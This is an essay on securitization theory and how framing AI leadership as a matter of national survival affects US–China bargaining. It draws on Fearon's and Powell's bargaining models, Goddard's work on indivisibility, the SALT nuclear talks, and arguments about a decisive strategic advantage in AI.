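# The Securitization of AI and Its Effect on Bargaining Between States

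## What it means to securitize an issue

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept that an issue threatens survival and so justifies measures outside the open debate, trade-offs and compromise of normal politics. The term comes from international relations and is unrelated to securitization in finance. Ole Wæver developed the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), drawing largely on the Cold War in Europe, and later scholars have applied it to migration, terrorism, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

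*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how AI has increasingly become a national security issue in the United States, where bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency now take part in overseeing it. This is relevant to diplomacy because states also bargain over AI, including trade in the chips it runs on and limits on its military use. Bargaining requires concessions, and people are slow to concede anything they think their survival depends on. So it matters whether American and Chinese talk about leading in AI amounts to securitization or is just rhetoric. Securitization theory sets a fairly demanding standard for telling them apart.

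### Security as a speech act

Wæver was a leading member of the Copenhagen School, a group at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute that also included Barry Buzan. During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to extend the idea of security from armies and borders to welfare, migration and the environment. Wæver had doubts about this because the word "security" has historically centred on defence and the state. Calling pollution a security problem therefore gives the state the main role and leads people to look for something to defend against, which Wæver wrote "is not always an improvement."

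Wæver asked what officials do when they use the word "security," rather than when a country is secure. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some utterances perform an action instead of describing something, such as saying "I do" at a wedding or naming a ship. Wæver treated "security" as a speech act of this kind. An official who applies the word to a development claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The claim has force because survival comes before other issues, which no longer matter if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit.

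In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a full framework on this idea in the book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives a compact account of its terms, and the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 can illustrate them:

- The securitizing actor is the person or group who declares the threat, usually someone whose office lends the claim weight. In 2003 this was President George W. Bush.
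- The threat is the danger that the actor points to: Iraq's supposed stock of weapons of mass destruction.
- The referent object is the thing that the actor says is in danger and that has an accepted claim to survive: the United States and its people.
- The audience consists of those whose acceptance the actor needs: Congress and the American public.
- Exceptional measures are actions that the audience would not accept under normal rules: here, a war to remove another country's government.

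The referent object can be a state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or a species. When it is larger than a state, such as humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritization. The measures also vary. In an online forum on the theory, a discussion beneath an essay by Watson listed four effects of securitizing moves, drawn from the 1998 book: they legitimate breaking rules, such as a ban on torture; they legitimate spending more on security agencies; they cut deliberation short; and they mark some group as an enemy. This list is more useful than the word "exceptional" because an observer can look for each effect separately.

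McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), objected that the framework is too narrow because it focuses on the speech of dominant actors, the moment they intervene, and threats alone. The objection carries some weight for a technology, which may come to be seen as a security matter through years of budgets and agency reports, without any one famous speech.

### The scale from private matter to matter of survival

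The Copenhagen School placed issues on a scale with three positions: non-politicized, politicized and securitized. For example, river flooding in an imaginary low-lying country could hold any of these positions.

At first, flooding is non-politicized. Farmers treat high water as bad luck and repair their own fields, and no ministry is involved. After a wet winter, flooding becomes politicized. Parliament debates a budget for dykes, towns argue over the route, and the finance minister asks how much hospitals will lose. The state now makes decisions and spends money on flooding, but in public and under its ordinary rules. Flooding becomes securitized when the government declares that the next flood could destroy the country, the people whose consent it needs agree, and engineers start taking land without a hearing. An issue can move through these stages even if the river behaves the same way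 throughout. It can also move back, which scholars call desecuritization.

The government's declaration is by itself only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization when the audience accepts it, and audiences sometimes refuse. Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe, where communist governments had for decades been able to stop unwelcome change by declaring it a threat to order, with allied tanks available to back them up. In 1989 this stopped working. The regimes had lacked popular legitimacy for a very long time, so public discontent alone cannot explain the timing. In Wæver's reading, the ruling elites had now stopped believing their own account, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to be the one to call for order.

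A securitizing move can do harm even when it succeeds. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), President Truman and Dean Acheson won funding for Greece and Türkiye, and then for the Marshall Plan, by stressing the global threat of communism. The same message contributed to the rise of Senator Joseph McCarthy and the Red Scare, which ruined lives across the country and reached members of Truman's own administration.

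### What the term leaves out

Securitizing an issue is different from putting it to military use. Wæver took the logic of security from war, in which each side faces an ultimate test and so has reason to use everything it has. But the structure of the contest is what matters, and Wæver called it a coincidence that the last resort has traditionally been military. An army that buys weather-forecasting software has not securitized the weather. By contrast, the communist governments of Eastern Europe treated economic ties and ordinary social contact with the West as security matters, though neither was military.

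Securitizing an issue requires claiming that survival is at stake and that normal rules must therefore be set aside. Hostility to a rival is not enough, since two governments can distrust each other, compete for markets and trade insults for years while both still believe they can settle their quarrel by compromise. It is less clear whether securitization also requires an enemy. Wæver was uneasy about "environmental security" partly because security has traditionally concerned a contest between wills, and people who pollute a river are not trying to overthrow a state.

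Securitizing an issue is different from accurately reporting a danger. An engineer who warns that a dyke will fail next winter has described a hazard. The warning becomes a securitizing move if the engineer adds that the nation will not survive the failure and that the government must act without the usual constraints.

The threat behind a securitized issue may or may not be real. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the term implies only that someone has portrayed the issue as a threat to survival and that the portrayal has persuaded people. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Iraq had usable weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no such stockpiles. A foreign army crossing the border is also a securitized issue in most countries, and that threat is real. The size of a danger does not predict how people will treat it either. Traffic kills far more people each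 year than terrorism does, yet governments securitized terrorism, not traffic, after September 2001.

Securitization theory does not assess whether a threat is real. Watson considers this a serious disadvantage for scholars who hope to advise governments, because it gives them no basis for separating real threats from constructed ones. That seems right. An analyst can use the theory to establish that officials have securitized AI, but needs other evidence to judge whether a rival's lead in AI would be dangerous.

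The term does not imply that securitizing is right or wrong. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", and most of the Copenhagen School shared that preference. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, partly disagrees. In *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that securitizing can even be a duty, but only after less harmful ordinary measures have demonstrably failed.

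### Threat framing, risk framing and normal politics

Governments often describe something as dangerous without calling it an emergency. Food safety rules and bank capital requirements both exist because something could go badly wrong, but they don't rely on emergency powers. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry argued that the Copenhagen School's theory had not properly accounted for this kind of politics, which he called "riskification". A plainer term is risk framing, which means presenting an issue as a source of possible harm that precaution and regulation can manage, with no enemy and no emergency. Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) later compared threat framing, risk framing and normal politics, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their comparison for AI. The table follows that adaptation and adds the flooding example.

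| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker claims | A direct harm threatens the survival of something valued | Certain conditions could lead to harm | The issue is one that policy can measure and adjust |
| What the plan aims at | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, given other goods |
| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
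| Flooding | Take land for dykes without a hearing | Map the flood zones and build the dykes higher than the forecast requires | Weigh the dyke budget against the hospital budget |

Vocabulary gives a first clue to whether a policy treats an issue as a threat or as a risk. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) lists "immediately", "survival" and "emergency" among the marks of threat language, and "probability", "long-term" and "resilience" among those of risk language. It also examines who receives responsibility (soldiers and police, or risk officials and insurers) and which tools the documents propose. All three are worth checking, because a government can change how it describes an issue without changing how it handles it. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, Sweden began to describe adaptation to climate change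 in the language of risk after extreme weather in 2005, but kept using existing tools and much the same organizations.

Scholars disagree on whether risk framing is a kind of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it "risk-based securitization", and Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, place it partway along a scale from normal policymaking to full securitization. Using "securitization" only for threat framing fits the 1998 definition better, since risk framing need not involve a claim about survival or a break with the rules. It also distinguishes the two framings, which have very different consequences for compromise.

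Risk framing also has faults. Barquet and colleagues studied climate adaptation in four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found that treating it as a risk to manage tended to take the politics out of it. Technical experts dominated, and wider questions about society received little attention. They also warn that portraying danger as present everywhere, every day, can end up justifying broad control of populations. For striking deals, though, risk framing has the advantage that parties can bargain over a safety margin because it is a quantity.

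### Whose acceptance counts

The 1998 book makes the audience's acceptance the test of success but gives little guidance on who the audience is or how to tell whether it has accepted. It requires only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, identifies this vagueness as one of the theory's main weaknesses.

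Some of the trouble comes from the idea of a speech act. A promise is complete as soon as someone makes it, but persuasion is complete only when the listener is convinced. In 1995 Wæver wrote as though security worked like a promise, so that a security problem exists when elites declare one. The 1998 book instead described an actor arguing and then convincing an audience. Oren and Solomon point out in *WMD WMD WMD* that this second account fits what Austin called acting *by* saying something, rather than *in* saying it. Scholars would not need to study audiences under the first account, but most later scholars have preferred the second.

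A securitizing move also usually has more than one audience. The review describes Mark Salter's proposal to separate popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. It also recommends looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers someone to act. Paul Roe's distinction between moral and formal support is perhaps the most useful here. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win public support for the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. So a move can succeed with the body that holds formal power while most of the public remains unconvinced. Where officials can adopt a policy by regulation, the audience whose formal support they need may be very small.

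### How exceptional a measure must be

The other dispute is over whether successful securitization requires extraordinary measures. Floyd (2015), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, observes that much security policy is not exceptional. If securitization succeeds only when extraordinary measures follow, the theory cannot easily account for such policy. Floyd adds that scholars chose this criterion themselves, which is odd in a theory that presents security as whatever people in politics make of it.

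Thierry Balzacq's own definition drops the distinction between normal and exceptional politics. According to the review, it requires an audience to see a threat as so grave that "a customised policy must be immediately undertaken to block it". The policy must be designed for the threat but need not break any rules. In later work, Floyd keeps a stricter standard, under which a speech and its acceptance by an audience must be followed by conduct out of the ordinary.

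Dutch flood policy shows why the choice of definition matters. The Netherlands has a special Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Mees and Surian read these far-reaching arrangements as signs of securitization, but laws, officials and budgets are also ordinary parts of government. Dutch flood defence looks like well-funded normal politics on the 1998 definition, but plausibly qualifies as securitized on Balzacq's. Many AI policies, including export controls, are similarly hard to classify because governments adopt them through regular legal procedures. A workable middle course is to ask whether the people whose consent the measure needed would have accepted it without the claim about survival, though this counterfactual question is often hard to answer.

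### A checklist

A statement about an issue is a securitizing move if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the speaker have the authority or standing to make such a claim count?
2. Does the speaker name a referent object and say that its survival is in danger, as opposed to its wealth, comfort or rank?
3. Does the speaker present the danger as direct and urgent, as opposed to a possible harm that regulation can manage?
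4. Does the speaker call for something that normal rules would not allow, or that people would normally refuse?

The move has become securitization if the answer to these is yes as well:

5. Did the audience with the power to authorize the measure accept the claim, for example by a vote, a budget or an order? (Public opinion is worth recording separately.)
6. Did the measure follow, and did those who took it justify it by the threat?
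7. Would that audience probably have rejected the measure without the claim about survival?

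## How talk of survival can close off a bargain

The questions on that checklist are all about politics within one country: who spoke, who agreed and which rules were set aside. A government could answer yes to all of them and still make deals abroad. For example, it might seize land for dykes without a hearing and, in the same month, sign an agreement with its upstream neighbour about how much water to release. So the United States and China may still be able to bargain over AI even if both have securitized it. Showing that they can't would take a further argument about what rival states can agree on and why they sometimes fail to. Political scientists have worked out most of that argument by studying war.

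### Why a deal normally exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why leaders fail to settle when they know beforehand that war will destroy things of value and that both sides would do better to reach the same outcome without fighting. Fearon thinks it isn't enough to answer, as many do, that each side expected to gain from the war, because a settlement could have given each side what it expected from war plus part of what the fighting would destroy.

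Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then A's share can fall anywhere between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists whenever fighting is costly.

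These costs are relative to the value of winning. Suppose two states want a good of size 1, each has a 0.5 chance of winning a contest for it, and contesting it costs each state 0.1. Contesting is then worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose leaders on both sides then become convinced that the good is ten times as valuable as they had thought, while the contest costs the same in money and lives. Relative to the stakes, the cost falls to 0.01, and the range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51. Securitizing talk that inflates the stakes therefore leaves less room for agreement, but still leaves some.

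Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling, so that they would take a sure half of the disputed good over a coin toss for all of it. And the states must be able to divide the good finely. Applying the model to AI also assumes that a technology race, like a war, is a costly gamble over something both sides want. This is roughly right, although a race has no clear start or finish and the runner-up usually keeps something.

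### How states miss the deal

Even if a bargaining range normally exists, states sometimes fail to settle within it. Fearon gives three possible reasons: private information, commitment problems and indivisibility. Talk of survival could make each of them worse.

Private information means that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't. If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Securitization tends to add secrecy, which makes it easier for governments to misjudge each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can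 undermine the trust that cooperation requires. Survival talk also makes statements less informative, because if officials describe every interest as vital, a rival can't tell which ones they would make sacrifices for.

A commitment problem arises when at least one side would later have reason to break a deal and can't prove that it won't. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to one version of this problem, in which power shifts rapidly and by a large amount. In this version, one state is weak today but will be strong in a few years. Its rival could attack now, while the rival has the advantage. To prevent an attack, the weak state has to promise the rival a generous share for years to come. But once the weak state is strong, it can demand better terms, and no court will enforce its promise. The rival foresees this, so it attacks while it still has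 the advantage.

Powell also works out how big the shift must be to cause a war. Let Δ be the rise in the weak state's chance of winning, and *d* the fraction of the good that fighting destroys. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it will fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. So if fighting would destroy a fifth of the good, the declining state will fight when it expects a shift of more than 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, which is some reason to think it applies to technology races too.

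An official who claims that the leading country in AI will soon be able to dominate all the others is forecasting a very large and fast shift in power. If both governments believe the forecast, neither can rely on a promise the other makes today, even when what they are bargaining over is easy to divide. This may be the most serious way that talk of survival damages bargaining over AI.

Fearon's last reason is indivisibility, which means that the parties cannot or will not divide the good at stake. One of his examples is the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the other two because states can usually pay each other or bring in other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The two princes could in principle have taken turns, but nobody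 proposed it because alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that it was unworkable at home. Fearon concludes that when an issue can't be divided, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself. Securitization is a domestic process that can make an issue indivisible in this way.

### What "we must lead" does to the numbers

Suppose each of the two states that would accept any split from 0.4 to 0.6 now believes that a share smaller than *t* would put its survival at risk, and so would be worth nothing to it. A settlement must then give each state at least *t*, which is possible only if *t* is at most 0.5.

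"We must not be dominated" and "We must lead" can both be securitizing moves. Each can present the nation's survival as being at stake, and a government could use either to justify secrecy or emergency spending. They affect the bargain differently because two rivals can both avoid being dominated but can't both lead. The first might put *t* at 0.3, which changes nothing because neither state would have accepted less than 0.4 anyway. The second puts *t* above 0.5, so no split works, since two states cannot both have more than half.

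Two states can sometimes reach a deal even when one demands the lead. If one insists on a share of 0.55 and the other only wants to avoid being dominated, the second can accept 0.45 because it expects only 0.4 from a contest. Bargaining fails when both insist on leading, or when one demands so much that the other prefers a contest.

The demand may also have more to do with rank than with survival. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that leaders often reason that lagging in AI will weaken a great power's status. Rank is indivisible, since only one country can be first. Governments can accept second place in many things, but they are much less likely to accept it once they have persuaded themselves that it is fatal.

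Now suppose the technology itself is dangerous, and racing carries a 0.3 chance of destroying the whole good for both sides. A state that races has a 0.7 chance of avoiding the disaster, and then an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.25. Each state will accept anything above 0.25, so the range in the original model widens to 0.25–0.75. Naming the technology as the threat therefore gives both sides more reason to settle, whereas naming the rival as the threat can eliminate the range.

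Fear of the technology does not always make a bargain possible, however. If both states still insist on more than half, no split is acceptable to both, even with a 0.3 chance of disaster. One of them would have to accept a share it considers worthless, while racing is still worth 0.25. In this example, the chance of disaster would have to reach 0.8 to make racing worthless too.

The range of possible deals also depends on whether both sides are afraid. If only state A believes in the danger, A will accept as little as 0.25, but B will still accept no less than 0.4. The range therefore widens only to include deals that are worse for A. This gives a government that is worried about AI a reason to hide its worry from a less worried rival, which brings back the problem of private information.

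| What the two states believe | What racing is worth | A's share in settlements that both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 to each | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The good is worth ten times as much | 0.49 to each, relative to the new stakes | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Each needs at least 0.3 to be safe | 0.4 to each | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Each needs at least 0.6 to be safe | 0.4 to each | None |
| Racing has a 0.3 chance of destroying everything | 0.25 to each | 0.25 to 0.75 |
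| Each needs at least 0.6, and racing has a 0.3 chance of destroying everything | 0.25 to each | None |
| Only A believes in the 0.3 chance of destruction | 0.25 to A, 0.4 to B | 0.25 to 0.6 |

### Could they toss a coin for it?

Fearon had allowed that an indivisible good might leave states with nothing to agree on, but Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even then. Fighting over such a good is in effect a lottery, so the two states could instead hold an actual lottery with the same odds and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed.

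In the example where each state needs 0.6, they could toss a coin for the whole good. The toss is worth 0.5 to each, while racing is worth only 0.4. They might also agree that one side will lead and pay the other for giving way, provided the other will accept money in exchange for safety.

The state that loses the coin toss gets nothing. If it can still race on even terms, racing is worth 0.4 to it, so it would do better to ignore the result. Powell compares this to two firms in a contract dispute, which will use arbitration to avoid the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. States have no equivalent of binding arbitration. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and that there are two basic explanations for war instead of three.

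Settling such a dispute by lottery seems logically sound, but the idea is less helpful as a guide to what governments might do, since it is hard to imagine a president explaining to voters that the country had staked its survival on a coin toss and lost. Side payments raise a similar problem. A leader who has claimed that survival comes before everything else has also claimed that it has no price, and will struggle to defend accepting payment for a concession.

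In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), the political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how leaders justify their claims to it. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes Goddard's account of how this happens. Politicians try to outbid each other, and choose language that will win support at home or put pressure on the opponent. Most aren't trying to start an intractable conflict, but their language appeals to some groups and alienates others, and it can trap them in positions where they can no longer treat the other side's claim as legitimate. The two sides then enter negotiations with incompatible demands.

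Goddard's main case is Ulster, where politicians were competing for support over Ireland's right to govern itself. In Goddard's view, nothing about the territory made it impossible to share, and later events seem to support this. The conflict over Ulster lasted most of a century and killed 3,624 people. Yet *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (Goddard, 2009) describes growing confidence from 1998 onward that Northern Ireland was moving toward permanent peace. If leaders can make a territory indivisible by the way they talk about it, it appears that they can sometimes make it divisible again in the same way.

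Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, complains that rational-choice theorists assume the problem away and overlook that indivisibility can be "a social, if not objective, reality". Goddard's disagreement with Powell is smaller than it sounds, because they address different questions, and a negotiator needs good answers to both: whether any agreement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting (Powell), and which agreements leaders are still able to consider (Goddard).

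Goddard's argument may not hold for AI, for two reasons. First, its cases concern territory that generations of people had lived and died for. Nobody has that kind of attachment to a lead in computing, so the claim to it may be easier to give up. Second, a demand that leaves no room for compromise may be sincere. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. As the British government learned more about Hitler, it became more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Softer British rhetoric would not have solved that problem, because rhetoric had not caused it.

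### Pressure at home

Goddard's lock-in depends on what each side can recognize as legitimate. Survival talk might also trap leaders more directly, by exposing them to punishment if they retreat. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* models a crisis in which a leader who backs down suffers "audience costs", which grow as the public confrontation goes on. This audience is whoever can punish the leader, and it may differ from the audience that must accept a securitizing move. On this view, a president who has told the country that it must lead in AI or perish would be punished heavily for signing an agreement to share the lead.

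There is little historical evidence for audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough that they could back down. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

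The study concerns threats to use force. "We must lead in AI" is not such a threat, but it is at least as vague, and so at least as easy to escape from. A government could probably find some measure on which it led, such as chips, the best models or the number of people using them.

Snyder and Borghard found audience costs playing a secondary role in a few cases where the public was hawkish before the leader made any threat. This suggests that survival talk could also hinder a bargain more slowly, since years of it may make the public more hawkish. A hawkish public will object to concessions whether or not the leader had promised to make none.

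Survival talk can also change who takes part in the decision. When leaders describe a rival's progress as a threat to the nation's survival, an official who proposes a concession may look naive or disloyal, and colleagues may stop inviting that official to meetings. Secrecy makes this easier because fewer people learn what the options were. The government could then end up racing without ever discussing a settlement it would have preferred. The Red Scare that followed Truman's warnings about communism shows how far suspicion can spread. But secrecy and exclusion don't always work against compromise, as the history of nuclear arms control shows.

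### Nuclear weapons: securitized and still negotiated

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, which shows that securitizing an issue does not always take it out of bargaining between states. Few issues have met the definition of securitization so completely. The weapons could have ended both countries within hours, and both governments surrounded them with secrecy and spent enormous sums on them. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013), recalls that American presidents and congressional leaders had supported strategic superiority. Senator Richard Russell expressed an extreme version of this view when he said that if humanity had to start again with another Adam and Eve, "I want them to be Americans".

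President Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the United States and the Soviet Union would negotiate limits on their strategic weapons, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. By May 1972 they had produced two agreements. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, for shooting down incoming missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

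The launcher limits were unequal, and they favoured the Soviet Union:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Richard Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on a promise of nuclear superiority. He could still accept these numbers because the agreement left out bombers and did not count warheads, and the United States had programmes under way to put several warheads on each missile. Krepon notes that it also had qualitative advantages in missiles, submarines and bombers. Nuclear strength had enough dimensions for each side to be ahead in some of them. Fearon doubts that many issues are truly indivisible because they can have several dimensions in this way. The omissions also made the deal fairly modest, since both sides remained free to add warheads and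 did.

Nixon had also changed what the United States said it needed. At a news conference in January 1969, a reporter asked how his call for superiority fitted with the "sufficiency" that his adviser Henry Kissinger preferred. Nixon replied that superiority might put the other side in an inferior position and give "great impetus to its own arms race". He thought sufficiency was the better term. His administration then wrote down what it meant. According to Krepon, there were four criteria:

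- American forces could retaliate after a surprise attack.
- The Soviet Union would have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
- The Soviet Union could not inflict significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer.
- American defences could limit the damage from small attacks or accidental launches.

Two rivals can meet all of these at once. In the terms of the worked example, the administration had lowered *t* from above 0.5 to 0.5 or less, while still treating Soviet missiles as a threat to national survival. *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, an extract from one of Nixon's foreign policy reports, adds that American forces should not give the Soviet Union reasonable grounds to think the United States is preparing a disarming attack.

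It is less clear that the word "sufficiency" made the deal possible. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said that it was "a good word to use in a speech" and meant nothing beyond that. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union had reached rough strategic parity by the time Nixon took office, as the State Department's Office of the Historian records. The United States could no longer get superiority at a reasonable price, so it stopped claiming to need it. The earlier failure to put atomic energy under international control, when the balance was far more lopsided, fits this explanation too. Parity was probably the main reason for the deal, and the new vocabulary helped Nixon defend the result against hawks at home. Nixon's case still counts against the idea that survival talk traps leaders, because he got out of it within a week of taking office.

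The domestic politics of the talks differed from what the theory would predict. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses Nixon's secret White House recordings to show how the two sides broke their deadlock in 1971 through private negotiations between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, did not know about these negotiations. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to stop leaks, and they believed that the advocates of compromise in their own government would give too much away, so they excluded the moderates and told almost no one else. They came to suspect the Soviets of playing the private and official channels against each other, and the White House had to invent a cover story for its own secretary of state. But the two sides still reached an agreement, which suggests that exclusion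 and secrecy matter less than what the people still involved want.

The two sides partly solved the problem of commitment. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, they checked compliance by "national technical means", mostly spy satellites. Missile silos are large and fixed in place, so neither side had to take the other's word. The arrangement proved fairly durable. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never ratified the follow-up treaty, SALT II, but both governments pledged to keep to its terms. Time.Graphics (2018), copying the State Department's history, notes that Ronald Reagan fiercely attacked SALT II in the 1980 campaign and then agreed to abide by it until it expired at the end of 1985. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

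Promises about AI may be harder to verify. According to several works in Hatz's review, AI is digital, hard to detect and useful for almost everything, so satellites would be of limited help in checking a promise about it. If talks on AI fail, the inability to verify a deal could well be a bigger reason than what officials have said about survival.

The weakest step in the argument is from "our survival is at stake" to "so we must have more than half". American leaders reasoned this way for years and then stopped, even though they had not decided that Soviet missiles were harmless. Détente had arguably begun to desecuritize the rivalry by then, although the missiles stayed on alert and the secrecy remained. The rest of the argument is stronger. If neither side can be safe without the lead, no split will satisfy them both, and a lottery or a payment requires trust that they don't have. Whether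 talk of survival can close off a bargain over AI therefore depends heavily on whether a country really would be unsafe without the lead.

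## The claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world

People who think no country can be safe without the lead in AI often quote Russian president Vladimir Putin, who said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was giving students a "science lesson" to open the school year on 1 September 2017. He also told them that AI was the future of all humankind and brought "colossal opportunities", along with threats that are hard to predict.

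Fewer people quote the rest of what Putin said. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some outlets had taken him to mean that Russia would use AI to take over the world, which wasn't quite what he said. Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it does with its nuclear technology. Russia's aspirations in AI may exceed its ability, according to *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, an article in the *RUSI Journal*. That would give Russia an obvious reason to oppose a monopoly, since it would be unlikely to win one.

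### From a prize to a threat

Putin's remark does not meet the criteria for a securitizing move, although he certainly had the authority to make one. He presented leadership in AI as a prize. He did not say that Russia's survival was in danger, describe an emergency, or ask for anything that normal rules would forbid. He came closest when he talked about drones. According to Pulse's *‘The nation that rules in AI would be ruler of the world’*, he predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. This was a forecast about warfare in general, and it did not identify an enemy.

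If the leader in AI will rule the world, everyone else will have to obey, so the prize is also a threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew this conclusion in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that the survival of the free world would then depend on staying ahead of China. He urged the laboratories to adopt the secrecy of a military programme and expected the government to end up running the work. The essay has a referent object, an urgent danger and exceptional measures, but Aschenbrenner held no public office.

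*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It treats unchallenged technological dominance as a matter of national security because rivals are racing too. The threat it describes is milder than Aschenbrenner's, because the plan focuses on what the winner gains, such as the power to set technical standards and a stronger economy and military, and says little about national survival. It still clearly identifies China as the main rival.

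### The argument in full

Neither Putin nor the Action Plan spells out why leading should matter so much. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead in AI gives its holder decisive power.
2. The lead lasts.
3. Only one party can hold it.
4. A rival who held it would dominate us.
5. Therefore, leading in AI outweighs other goals.

The first premise describes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Most people who take the premise seriously are thinking of AI that speeds up AI research, since a slightly better chatbot wouldn't provide such a lead. Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run a very large number of copies at once to design better AI, which then does the research even better. Aschenbrenner thought this could compress a decade of progress into a year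 or less.

Such a loop would make a small lead more valuable. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months later. If AI improves at its ordinary pace, the rival stays six months of progress behind. If AI research speeds up tenfold and stays at that pace, the same delay puts the rival five years of ordinary progress behind. Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition defeated an Iraqi army whose equipment was decades older.

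The argument also doesn't depend on the lead lasting for decades. A year might be enough if the leader could use it to disable a rival's weapons or make its own position permanent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists three more ordinary reasons supporters give for why a lead might last: the leader builds data centres that others can't afford (OpenAI estimated that one very large site could cost $100 billion), export controls keep the best chips away from rivals, and customers find it expensive to move once a company's models are built into their software.

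Some supporters also want the lead for the sake of safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to check whether its systems are under control and still be in front, which a country two months ahead can't do. I think this is the most attractive part of the case, since it treats the lead as a way to be more careful.

### Whether a lead gives decisive power

Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. Such technologies have uses across the economy, but their benefits come only as organisations rebuild their work around them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained more power by spreading these technologies widely than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States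 pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to the United States having more engineers who could bring new machine tools into ordinary factories.

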